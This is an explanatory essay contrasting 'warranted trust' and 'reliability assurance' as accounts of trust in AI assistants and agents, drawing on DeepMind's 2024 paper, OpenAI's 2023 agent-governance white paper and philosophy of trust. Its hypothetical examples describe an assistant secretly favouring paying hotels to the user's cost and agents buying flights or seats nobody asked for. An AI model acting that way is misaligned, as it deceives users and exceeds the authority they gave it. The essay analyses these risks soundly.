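# Warranted trust and reliability assurance: two accounts of trust in AI assistants and agents

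## What it means to trust, rely on or have confidence in an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person through ordinary conversation. Developers usually call the system an agent when it pursues a goal through many steps and chooses the steps itself. A user who gives an agent a task also gives it some power to harm her, which is why trust matters here. For example, a user might tell a travel agent of this kind that she has to be in Lisbon from Tuesday to Friday, enter her card details and go back to work. The agent then searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in her name and pays. This can save her an hour or so, but the agent might also buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month.

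Before she hands over the card, she would ask different questions under the two accounts of trust. On the warranted-trust account, she should trust the agent only as far as good evidence shows that it deserves trust. She would ask whether it is good at booking travel and whose interests it serves, including whether a hotel chain pays the company behind it for a place at the top of the list. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research set this account out most fully in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), under the name "justified trust". On the reliability-assurance account, trust follows from a demonstrated record and working safeguards. She would ask how often the agent gets bookings like hers right, and what would prevent a mistake from losing her money, such as a spending limit or an approval screen before payment.

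"Reliability assurance" is a label for a pattern in the documents that developers publish about running agents. Nobody has published it as a theory, so it has no standard statement and no author has had to defend it. It also overlaps a good deal with warranted trust. Manzini's group count competence among the things that justify trust, and a spending limit protects the user from a disloyal agent as well as an error-prone one. The two accounts differ once the agent has a good record and the safeguards work, because the user then has little more to find out under reliability assurance, but under warranted trust she still needs to know whose interests the agent and its developer serve.

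### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguished trust from reliance long before anyone built an AI assistant. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier observed that people often keep relying on others they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food on the local shop's shelves, shoppers may have no choice but to keep using the shop and rely on the security guards to frighten poisoners off. On Baier's view, these shoppers have stopped relying on other people's good will towards them. Habits, fear and self-interest can all make a person predictable without any good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Baier therefore defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not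 expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

One of her examples applies rather well to a company that sells an AI agent. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard the food, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while that doesn't conflict with his profits. The developer of an AI travel agent has a commercial reason to keep it from booking the wrong city, because users would notice and leave, but no such reason to turn down a commission that users never see.

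Baier also described trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B needs discretion to look after C, and can fail by taking on too much. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions. An AI travel agent that buys a business-class seat because the user once mentioned a bad back fails in the same way. Baier thought that normal people pick up cues about the limits of what they have been entrusted with, but a user has to find out whether an AI system does.

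Most theorists have since dropped the emphasis on good will, according to C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which cites Onora O'Neill's counterexample of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, still distinguishes trust from reliance. She relies on the noise of children in the school yard at midday to remind her to take lunch, but if the headteacher keeps them indoors one day, nothing follows about the headteacher's trustworthiness. For Hawley, trust differs from reliance because it involves a commitment, regardless of motives or good will, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. This makes her account easier to apply to a corporation, whose promises are easy to identify even though it is hard to say what its good will would consist in.

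Karen Jones wrote in 1996, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", because only things with wills can have good will. She counted firms and government bodies among the things with wills. Many philosophers deny that current AI systems qualify and regard talk of trusting them as a category error. Manzini and colleagues accept that these systems lack the motives that betrayal requires but still defend the word "trust", with arguments of unequal strength. They argue that users can trust an agent in a derived sense, through the people who designed or checked it. They also argue that many people experience their dealings with a machine as trust, even though they know it is a machine, and that this experience leaves them open to harm whether or not the word is correct.

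The argument from unpredictability seems the weakest. It says that people can trust AI systems, and not merely rely on them, because reliance presupposes regular behaviour, AI systems are often opaque and irregular, and uncertainty is a mark of trust. But a bus in heavy traffic is unpredictable too, and Mackenzie Graham (2021), in *Data for sale*, uses that case to illustrate a failure of reliance, because the late passenger would not be justified in feeling betrayed by the driver. Unpredictability makes reliance risky without turning it into trust. The derived route is stronger for the travel agent, because the company that built it has interests and makes commitments.

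### Whether a company can be trustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or thing they might trust. Someone can therefore trust what is untrustworthy, or fail to trust what is trustworthy. Graham describes a company that reliably disciplines employees guilty of sexual harassment, but only to avoid bad publicity. Its staff may trust it to keep them safe, but it does not deserve that trust because its conduct would change as soon as the risk of bad publicity changed.

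Hawley doubted that this distinction is worth keeping for organisations. She argued that trustworthiness in individuals is an admirable trait that parents try to instil in their children, while reliability is merely useful. She thought we could explain and justify much of what we do in dealing with companies, hospitals and political parties in terms of reliability alone. She did not claim to have shown that group trustworthiness does not exist. But if she is right that we lose little by doing without the idea of group trustworthiness, reliability assurance loses little by leaving the developer's motives aside.

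Two replies appeared in 2023. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, grants that Hawley shifted the burden of proof and tries to meet it with an account of trust based on commitments. Fricker (2023), in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'*, objects that anyone who judges institutions by reliability alone cannot explain what has gone wrong in them. Her example is the Reid Technique, an interrogation method used by US police. The travel example supports her objection. Suppose one company's agent overcharges three users in a hundred because of a software fault, and another's overcharges the same proportion because a manager found that three in a hundred would not complain. An engineer can fix the fault, but the manager will probably try to overcharge more users next year. A user choosing between these companies has good reason to care about this difference, which a reliability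 figure does not show.

### Confidence in outside rules

People often deal safely with strangers whose motives they don't know. A client can rely on a lawyer's degree and certification, and on the courts, without having to believe that the lawyer cares about anything except money. Graham uses the word "confidence" only for this kind of reliance, and explains it as "assured reliance", which means acting as though something will happen because the rules of the surrounding system give some guarantee that it will. For example, a driver goes through a green light out of confidence in the traffic rules, without trusting the other drivers.

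Graham argued that the public should not place any trust in companies that want patients' health data. Companies have legitimate aims, profit above all, that may conflict with the public's interests, and outsiders can seldom watch a company closely enough to verify its motives. Trust in a company is also only a means to some result, whereas trust between friends is valuable in itself. Reliability would not be enough either, since a company could reliably misuse the data. Misuse also calls for blame and sanctions, whereas a failed prediction alone does not. Graham therefore wanted laws, contracts and audits that secure good conduct whatever a company's motives are.

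Similarly, if the law requires the card issuer to refund payments the user never authorised, she can let the agent use her card freely with less thought about who built it. Confidence can also be misplaced. Graham mentions people who rely on a direct-to-consumer genetic test because they wrongly assume that only reliable tests reach the market. A user might assume, with no better grounds, that the law already forbids a booking agent to take undisclosed commissions.

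Graham acknowledges that rules can replace trust only up to a point. The more decision-making power a person hands over, the more they depend on trust and the less on confidence. An AI travel agent is useful because it makes decisions for the user. A rule can stop it from spending more than $500, but it is hard to write a rule for what counts as a sensible layover or when a cheaper hotel is too far from the conference, and a conflict of interest can go unnoticed in such choices.

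### Trust as no longer checking

Nguyen describes a form of trust that needs no beliefs about anyone's motives. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope, a walker trusts the ground, and Nguyen goes where his online calendar sends him without asking whether it is right. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, having nothing else to stand on, but tests each step and so does not trust it. This trust is a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees and is compatible with occasional doubt.

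Philosophers have found it odd to speak of betrayal by the ground. Nguyen answers that people build such things into their own activity, so the shock when the ground gives way resembles the shock when their memory fails or their hand shakes. He offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the forms that only agents can receive. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also extends trust to objects and surroundings, as a stance that people must already have before they can form any justified beliefs.

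In the travel agent example, Nguyen's distinction identifies a change that other definitions miss. At first the user reads every itinerary before she approves the payment, so she is relying on the agent. Some months later she taps "approve" without reading, and now she trusts it in Nguyen's sense, although her opinion of the company may not have changed. The approval screen is still there, but it no longer works as a safeguard because it depended on her questioning what it showed her.

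*Caveat Usor*, a philosophical paper on trust in AI, adopts Nguyen's definition and adds the condition that users should maintain "epistemic vigilance", a readiness to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. This readiness is compatible with trust because it is only a disposition, whereas an active search for faults would be incompatible. The advice seems sound for anyone who watches the system at work. But a user who is asleep while her agent rebooks a cancelled flight can't see signs of malfunction, so another person or system has to watch for them.

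### What people judge, and how well they judge it

The most widely used list of what makes someone trustworthy comes from management research. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a 2025 conceptual paper by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, describes the model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed for organisations in 1995. The model has three parts. Ability covers the skills that matter in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Lee and See adapted the list to automated systems in 2004, and Manzini and colleagues combine benevolence and integrity into what they call alignment.

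| What the user wants to know | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (people) | Lee and See (automation) | Manzini and colleagues (AI assistants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it find and book the right trip? | Ability | Performance | Competence |
| Does it, or its developer, want her to do well out of the trip? | Benevolence | Purpose | Alignment |
| Does it work in a way she would accept? | Integrity | Process | Alignment |

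The rows do not match exactly. Integrity in a person is a matter of principle, whereas "process" in Lee and See is the degree to which the system's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals, which is close to competence. The model lost a moral element when it was adapted from colleagues to machines. That did little harm for a machine such as an autopilot, which has no commercial stake in where the plane goes. For an agent that chooses between paying advertisers, the older wording is more useful, and its phrase about the profit motive sets a test that few vendors would pass.

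Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how much the system deserves it. A user who trusts the travel agent too much stops checking its work too soon, while one who trusts it too little does by hand what it would have done correctly. Automation researchers have named two common errors. In automation bias, people tend at first to overestimate how trustworthy a system is for certain tasks. In algorithm aversion, they underestimate it after seeing it fail. The same user could plausibly make both errors, approving everything until the first wrong date and then refusing to use the agent again, even though its error rate had not changed.

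Schlicker and colleagues complain that researchers define and measure "trust calibration" in too many ways, and they focus on the step before it, in which a person forms a perception of a system's actual trustworthiness. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues, much as they infer that a talkative person in bright clothes is an extravert. The inference is accurate only if the system offers relevant cues and the person notices them and weighs them properly. With an AI travel agent, the easiest cues to notice are a fluent confirmation message and a friendly tone, but neither has much to do with whether the dates are right. The agent's record of failed bookings would be highly relevant, but it is stored on the developer's servers, where users can't see it. People also pass on their judgements, including any mistakes, when a certificate or a friend's recommendation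 becomes a cue for the next user.

### Whether to trust, and how much

Writers on trust often merge the question of whether trust is justified at all with the question of how much trust is proportionate. A user's trust in an agent to book her travel is justified if she has good reason to believe the agent deserves it. How much trust is proportionate determines whether she should let it book a family holiday or only a $60 train ticket, and whether she should look at the itinerary first.

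The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" broadly, to cover trust that is justified, well-grounded or simply plausible. Manzini and colleagues are more exact, separating trust that is reasonable on the user's evidence from trust in something that really is trustworthy. They say the agent's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but their account is mainly about evidence because users have to work from it. "Justified" means only that the user has good reason to trust, not that she would be wrong to refuse.

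A user can get one question right and the other wrong. Suppose one user knows the agent's success rate precisely and sets her spending limit accordingly. She is well calibrated about its competence but may have no grounds for thinking that it searches on her behalf. Another user has excellent grounds for trusting the agent to book domestic trains, and relies on those same grounds when he lets it arrange a journey through four countries that requires visas.

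The matter of degree has a simple arithmetical core. The following rule is illustrative and comes from no developer's document. Let a successful booking be worth B to the user, let a failure cost her L, and let p be the chance of success. On average she gains from delegating when

pB − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L / (B + L).

Suppose a good booking by the agent saves her $20 worth of time and a bad one costs her $400. The threshold is then 400/420, or about 95%. One failure cancels the gain from twenty successes, so an agent that is right 90% of the time would lose her money on average.

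The formula also shows the effect of a safeguard. Suppose an approval screen lets her catch most errors before payment, so that the average failure costs only $40, but reading the screen takes half the time she saved and reduces B to $10. The threshold falls to 80%. Reliability and safeguards can therefore substitute for each other to some degree, and it makes sense for developers to consider them together. The stakes also explain why trust and behaviour diverge. Schlicker and colleagues note that people who trust a system highly may still do the task themselves when the risk looks high. In the formula, this is a larger L at the same p.

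The rule has no term for whose interests the agent serves. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when by design it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. If the agent never misses a booking but always picks a hotel that costs $30 more than an equally good one she isn't shown, each success saves her $20 worth of time and still leaves her $10 worse off. No value of p then makes delegation worthwhile. She will probably go on entering $20 for B, because she can see the time she saved but not the cheaper hotel.

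The rule also assumes that she knows p. To learn it from experience, she would need about 62 bookings in a row without a failure before she could be 95% confident that the success rate was above the threshold, even assuming that all bookings are alike and independent of each other. At six trips a year this would take ten years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. So she has to take the figure from someone else. If it comes from the developer, which knows far more than she does about how the agent works and what tests it has passed, her estimate of the agent's competence already depends on trust in the developer's honesty. If it comes from an independent tester, her estimate depends on confidence in the rules that keep the tester independent.

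## Google DeepMind's account of justified trust, 2024

A user who relies on a developer's figure for its agent's success rate has to trust the developer as well as the agent. Manzini and colleagues built their account around this point and presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) contains much the same argument in Chapter 12 and a fuller case against human-like design in Chapter 10.

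The FAccT paper is theoretical and involved no experiments with users. It called the risks it described speculative, because capable assistants that act for people across many areas of life did not yet exist. It took a philosophical approach partly because some experimental studies treat trust as something to build up so that people will adopt a product. A company could use such findings to win trust that its system does not deserve. The paper's authors work for Google, which has a product in this market, Gemini, that the paper lists among the early examples.

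### Four conditions for a trustworthy assistant

Manzini and colleagues consider assistants that take a broad instruction, such as organising a birthday party, and work out the steps themselves. An assistant might lack the skill to carry out a step safely. It might also carry out every step well but still do something the user didn't want, because it misread her instruction or because its developer had other aims. Manzini and colleagues therefore set out four conditions, covering the competence and alignment of both the assistant and its developer.

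| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | a.1: it has the capabilities its job requires | a.2: it is aligned with the user's values and interests |
| Developer | b.1: it is competent to build an assistant with those capabilities | b.2: it has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant aligned with the user |

Users can misjudge any of these. Chatbots produce believable text even when it is false, marketing exaggerates what they can do, and people tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent. The danger is greatest when the user can't check the answer, such as when someone with no financial training lets an assistant manage her savings. She might also underestimate an assistant she has used for years because she doesn't know that an update lets it make payments or imitate her voice on the phone. According to Google DeepMind's account, researchers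 have neglected over-trust in the developer's competence, where users assume that a company that can sell an assistant can also show that it is safe.

Alignment can fail by accident or because of the developer's own aims. The paper's example of an accident is a medical assistant that a developer has fine-tuned on Reddit posts by people with no medical training. Although the developer meant no harm, the assistant's advice is convincing but unsafe. The paper illustrates conflicting aims with the assistant that favours airlines and hotels that pay.

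Only the developer's alignment condition mentions motives and commitments. This fits the authors' view that AI systems have neither, and it means an assistant can count as aligned simply because its behaviour serves the user. The FAccT paper's wording seems better than Chapter 12's looser definition of alignment trust as trust that an assistant "and/or its developers" have the right motives.

According to the 2024 account, an assistant can meet its two conditions only if its developer meets the other two. That is too strong if it means that bad motives always produce a bad assistant. A company that cares only about profit might build an excellent travel-booking assistant because it expects users to notice anything worse. The claim makes more sense if it is about the future. A developer can change an assistant overnight with an update, so a user who plans to rely on it next year needs to know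 what the company will want then, and she can learn little about that from this year's good bookings.

### Trust that fits the evidence

The four conditions describe a trustworthy assistant, but a user cannot directly observe whether they hold. A footnote therefore makes justified trust depend on the evidence the user has.

Justified trust can therefore be misplaced. The paper mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case in which a company betrayed its customers. Before the scandal broke, a buyer who had read the official test results had good reason to believe them, so on the footnote's definition her trust was justified even though the company was cheating. Conversely, if someone picks a travel agent for its cheerful voice, his trust is unjustified even if the agent turns out to be trustworthy.

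When the paper sets out the four conditions, however, it uses "justified" to mean that the trust is placed in something actually trustworthy. The argument is easier to follow if the conditions are taken as what trustworthiness consists of, and the evidence discussed later as how a user finds out whether they hold.

### The case against human-like design

Manzini and colleagues think human-like design often leads users to trust an assistant's alignment without giving them evidence of it, which is a problem if trust should follow evidence. A realistic voice and a friendly manner make an assistant seem familiar, and the user forms an emotional tie to it and comes to see it as sharing her interests. This can happen even if she doesn't believe it cares about her, because people form such bonds even when they know they are talking to a machine. An assistant's role can also mislead her. Someone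 who asks an AI medical assistant for advice may expect the commitment to her health that professional duties require of a doctor, but AI development has no comparable tradition of professional norms.

A little probability shows why friendliness is such poor evidence. Call a travel agent loyal if it ranks hotels only by what suits the user. Then

odds that a friendly agent is loyal = prior odds × P(friendly | loyal) / P(friendly | disloyal).

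If every developer makes its agent friendly, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the friendliness. Suppose instead, to use invented figures, that 60% of loyal agents are friendly but 90% of disloyal ones are, because companies with something to hide try harder to be liked. A user who began with even odds should then lower her estimate that a friendly agent is loyal from 50% to 40%. The paper suggests that developers' wish to make assistants appealing may be driving the feelings that users mistake for signs of alignment.

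Chapter 10 lists the features that lead people to treat a system as human. An assistant may refer to its own history, feelings or preferences, call the user its best friend, or bring up something the user told it last month. It may also have a face, a voice or a human name. Gabriel and colleagues don't claim that each of these is harmful in itself, and developers don't add them all on purpose. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Gabriel and colleagues cite a finding that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain statements that would sound human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. A developer that removes the avatar and the name may therefore still have a human-like assistant, and would have to test for this.

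The authors accept that developers want users to trust their products, and see no harm in trust that matches a system's real ability. They think it "arguably less appropriate" to encourage trust that rests on feelings of closeness. Users who feel close to an assistant tell it things they would normally tell only a friend or relative, and they may let it make decisions for them. Some users of voice assistants have been reluctant to swap theirs for an equally capable one. This attachment also makes it harder for customers to leave a company that treats them badly, and leaving is one of the few means of control they have.

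There is near-consensus that AI systems should disclose that they are AI, and Chapter 10 cites evidence that people are less willing to endorse AI-written health messages when they are labeled as such. But people bond with systems they know are machines, which suggests that disclosure has a limit. A user who has read the label may still believe that the system is on her side.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* allows an exception for some friendly assistants. A maths tutor might behave warmly so that young pupils are more willing to work with it and get better at calculus, which they want for themselves. The paper treats this as acceptable provided that the warmth creates no false beliefs about the tutor's competence or alignment. Developers would need to study users to identify such cases, as the paper recommends, because inspecting the design alone won't show what users come to believe.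 Even this example carries a privacy risk, since a pupil who thinks the tutor likes her may confide in it about much more than calculus, and Chapter 10 describes children as especially open to privacy harms.

Making every assistant cold would not solve the problem either, because people who distrust a good assistant lose its benefits. The paper predicts that this distrust will be more common among older people and among communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged. If assistants come to control access to healthcare or government benefits, those groups could fall further behind.

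### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues think users need evidence from three levels: the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation that builds it, and third-party governance.

At the design level, developers should invest in alignment research, evaluate assistants throughout development, and monitor how they behave after release. The authors want these evaluations to cover people as well as models, because testing the model alone won't show whether its users believe too much of what it tells them.

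Google DeepMind's account gives three reasons why good design is not enough to justify trust. First, large models can behave in ways that nobody predicted, although researchers dispute how often new capabilities appear abruptly. Second, assistants interact with the outside world, including other assistants, as when two compete for the same concert tickets for different users. Third, an assistant that people use every day collects intimate information, and its design does not guarantee that the company will handle that information as users want.

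This is why the account also covers how the company conducts itself. The company can publish principles, set up internal review bodies to apply them, and pay a separate team to attack its own models. It can also publish a framework for managing risks and commit enough money to carry it out. But one company cannot deal alone with effects on a whole society, such as job losses. It may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and its commercial aims may conflict with its promises. The field also lacks settled standards, so companies partly work by trial and error. According to Chapter 12, companies also improve their reputation as soon as they sign up to a commitment, but face few concrete consequences if they break it.

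Regulators, standards bodies, auditors and civil society groups can check whether a company's internal monitoring is sound, hold the company to account, and give users a way to seek redress. The paper argues less directly that governance would be insufficient by itself, but it does raise the "many hands" problem, which arises when one company trains a model and another turns it into an assistant. The company that trained the model may not foresee every use of it, and the company that built the assistant may not have full access to the model, so it can be unclear who should answer for a failure. Outside reviewers also depend on what companies document, since they can't check test results that were never recorded.

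### How far documents can replace trust

The account is closest to reliability assurance in its treatment of documentation. Manzini and colleagues say that in certain cases evidence "can largely replace the need for direct trust in developers". They are referring to "verifiable claims", a term that Brundage and others used in earlier work for statements precise enough to be proven false. For example, "we accept no payment from hotels" would qualify if somebody could inspect the accounts, but "we put users first" would be too vague.

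The concession follows from a principle in the philosophy of trust that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. If a travel agent came with excellent documentation, its user would need little trust in its maker. She would be close to what Graham calls confidence and to the position that reliability assurance recommends.

Google DeepMind's account limits the concession in two ways. Companies often write such documents for regulators and experts, so someone has to communicate them to the public before users can benefit. Since assistants are complex and act with some autonomy, documents can also only signal trustworthiness, so some need for trust remains. A footnote in Chapter 12 adds that a hostile tester's failure to disprove a claim does not make the claim true.

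Documents will probably replace trust in an agent's competence more easily than trust in its alignment. Ten thousand test bookings give a fairly good estimate of how often an agent books the wrong date. They are much weaker evidence of what it does when the developer stands to gain at the user's expense, because the tests may include few such situations or none, and the developer usually chooses the tests. The concession therefore brings the account much closer to reliability assurance on competence, but for alignment users still depend on the developer's honesty or on someone able to inspect its conduct.

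### Whether trust in a machine is a category error

The most basic objection to the account is that nobody can trust an AI assistant at all. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* to answer it. According to the argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they are not untrustworthy either, because neither term applies to them, just as colour terms do not apply to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense".

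The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on any one theory of trust. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, first published in 2020, Joshua Hatherley considers several. Russell Hardin held that we trust people when we believe their interests include our own, and Karen Jones held that trust requires optimism about their good will. Others say that trust obliges the trusted person at least to try. An AI system used in medicine seems to satisfy none of these accounts.

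In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis illustrate the possible consequences of this confusion with a news report about a couple who sued Google after Google Maps directed them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. Navigation apps aren't presented as protecting drivers from crime, but the couple apparently expected the route to take their safety into account. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think people should speak of relying on voice assistants rather than trusting them. They suggest that talk of trust persists because the assistants do so many things that it is hard to specify what one relies on them for, because they behave like social partners, and because they usually state things without indicating how uncertain they are.

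Manzini and colleagues' appeal to users' experience doesn't really answer the category-error objection, because a critic can say that people who experience trust in a machine are making that mistake. It still gives developers a reason to study the experience, since a mistaken attitude can do harm. Manzini and colleagues greatly weaken their appeal to uncertainty in a footnote, where they concede that uncertainty between people concerns motives, whereas uncertainty about AI comes from its opacity and the complexity of its surroundings.

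Gabriel and colleagues' best reply is still that trust in the assistant derives from trust in the people behind it. The critic can then say that the user trusts the company and only relies on its assistant, but this would change the account very little. The two conditions on the assistant would become conditions for sensible reliance, the two on the developer would remain conditions for trust, and users would need the same evidence as before. Gabriel and colleagues even find the objection useful, because it reminds people that there are humans behind the machine and makes it harder for companies to use the phrase "trustworthy AI" just to appear ethical.

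*AI and Trust*, an essay on schneier.com, describes a different category error, which may matter more in practice. You can ask a friend to take a package across town or pay the Post Office to do it. The friend is reliable because of morals and reputation, while the Post Office is reliable mainly because of laws and technology. People confuse the two because they use the word "trust" for both. The DeepMind paper warns of the same confusion when it says that a user may think of her assistant as a trusted friend.

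### Later attempts to settle the dispute

Some philosophers have tried to remove the category error by redefining trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, answered Hatherley by dropping the assumption that trust describes only relations between people. Zanotti and colleagues distinguish trust in AI from trust between people and use the term for the ethical side of how people design and use AI systems. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's view that trusting medical AI means giving a system discretion to answer important questions. Nickel's account suits agents fairly well, because a user who gives an agent her payment card also lets it make decisions for her.

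Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, goes furthest in this direction. He takes reliance as the basic relation and treats trust as a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is. A user who gets good results with little monitoring trusts the system more than one who gets the same results by checking every step. Ferrario hopes that measuring trust this way will bring some order to experimental work, which reviewers have found largely inconsistent. But he deliberately separates trust in AI from expectations of good will, so a user who adopted his definition would need another way to ask whether the developer of an AI travel agent is working for her.

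Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, defends the critics' conclusion with a more demanding argument. He distinguishes trust in persons from trust in objects, such as parachutes, and argues that generative AI deserves neither as a source of information. A trustworthy informant has to present what she believes to be true. He borrows the example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but they would feel betrayed if they learned she believed none of it. In Pritchard's view, generative AI doesn't understand what it produces and so cannot believe it, although he notes that some researchers disagree. This rules out trusting it as one trusts a person.

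Pritchard's argument about objects bears more directly on the DeepMind account, because it suggests that a good success rate may not be enough for competence. He calls an outcome "safe" only if it could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute might open 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fail on every jump. It would be statistically reliable, but Pritchard would not call it trustworthy, since it could easily have failed even when it worked. He thinks generative AI resembles this parachute because it is usually right but fundamentally indifferent to truth, as its invented references show.

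Pritchard makes a good case that a system can be reliable without being safe, but it is less clear that this applies to every use of generative AI. He infers the danger from the kinds of mistakes these systems make, including image descriptions that change when someone alters pixels in ways people can't see, for which he cites work from 2019. He does not measure how easily their successes could have been failures, and this could differ a good deal between tasks such as recalling an obscure reference and booking a flight through a system that rejects invalid dates. He confines his argument to AI as a source of information, and says only that he doubts AI agents will escape the problem.

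His remedy also resembles reliability assurance in that both rely on safeguards, which can make an outcome safe even when one part of the system isn't. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that one failure won't easily kill them, and users can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output against independent support.

These authors still disagree about what trust in AI is. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the impression that the link between trustworthy AI and reliance is not well defined, and that it is still unclear what trusting AI means beyond relying on it. The DeepMind account doesn't need to resolve this, as long as it attributes motives to the developer and requires only suitable capabilities and behaviour of the assistant.

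### How much evidence is enough

A more practical difficulty is that the account sets no standard for when a user has enough evidence. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of the FAccT paper, leaving to future work the question of when evaluations of an assistant are sufficient for justified trust. Their sense of "justified" is undemanding enough that two people could look at the same documents and one could reasonably hand over her card while the other reasonably refused. But a regulator or a company that has to decide whether to release an assistant needs a firmer standard.

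To judge competence, a user can work out the success rate she needs, which rises with the stakes, but she has no comparable standard for alignment. The account leaves open whether one clean audit of a company's payments would be enough, and how long the result should count after the company changes its model or owner.

The account also does not explain how to combine the three levels. It requires effective measures at all three for trust to be justified. Read strictly, this means that a user in a country with no outside oversight of AI assistants could not have fully justified trust in any assistant, however well the company designed it and ran its own affairs. A looser reading would let strong evidence at one level make up for weak evidence at another, but that would require weights, which the account does not provide.

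Google DeepMind's account also raises, but does not answer, the question of whose interests and values an assistant should serve, given that what a user wants may harm her or other people. This makes the alignment condition harder to apply. Suppose a user tells her AI travel agent to book a flight with a 35-minute connection that she will probably miss, or to reserve six restaurants for the same evening so that she can choose later. Until someone decides what an aligned assistant would do in such cases, no evidence can show that hers is aligned.

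## OpenAI's 2023 white paper on agents: trust through reliability and limits

In December 2023, six months before Manzini and colleagues presented their account of justified trust, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on running agents safely. It proposed seven practices for the companies that build agents and the people who use them, and listed the questions to be answered before those practices could become firm rules. The paper was about safety and accountability, and it used the word "trust" without defining it, so readers have to infer what it means from context.

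### Reliable enough to trust

Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. The better a system can adapt to reach complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision", the more of an agent it is. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances is more of an agent than one whose driver has to hold the wheel. Shavit and colleagues also say that agents, unlike a model that only answers questions, can take many kinds of action and are "reliable enough" that a reasonable user could, in certain defined circumstances, trust them to act on complex goals for her.

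This definition makes trust a consequence of reliability, so the white paper is a clear case of reliability assurance. The paper includes alignment as "user-alignment", the tendency of a system to follow the goals its user sets, which is close to the DeepMind condition that the assistant be aligned. But it has no counterpart to DeepMind's condition on the developer's motives. Shavit and colleagues want to hold companies accountable for harm so that they have an incentive to prevent it, whatever their motives. This approach resembles Graham's confidence in outside rules.

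"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recognises that people can trust agents too much. An agent may succeed on average and still fail in rare but important cases, which a company in a hurry can miss. Suppose a software company believes that a competitor is letting agents write code without supervision, and feels it has to do the same. If the agents' code occasionally contains serious security flaws, every firm in the market ends up exposed, even though each would have preferred to go slower.

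### Who answers for the plane ticket

The paper's main example is a user who asks her agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and she notices too late to get a refund. The developer, which trained the model, could have made it more reliable and better at following users' goals. The deployer, which built the product on that model, could have required her approval before any purchase. The user could have refused to give purchasing power to a system known to be less than fully reliable. The airline could also have asked for a human's consent.

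Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) called this a diffusion of responsibility and warned that it may leave nobody with an incentive to fix the problem. He also described a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge rejected the argument.

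Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They propose agreeing in advance on what each party should do, so that after a failure people can find out who didn't do it. Courts, insurers and regulators could all use these agreed duties. They make no firm recommendation on how to divide responsibility, and suggest in a footnote that it depends on the setting. For example, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, but more may fall on the company when it sells the same agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

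A user who trusts an agent therefore depends on several companies to do their part. She can see whether the product asks for her approval, but not how well the developer trained the model. This is the "many hands" problem raised in the DeepMind paper.

### Testing for the task

Testing supplies the evidence for trust. Shavit and colleagues say that the deployer or the user should check whether an agent can do the intended task reliably across the conditions it is likely to meet. This is hard because agents often have to take many correct actions in a row, so that rare errors compound. The paper gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. If each step succeeds with probability p and a task needs n steps, then

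P(the whole task succeeds) = pⁿ.

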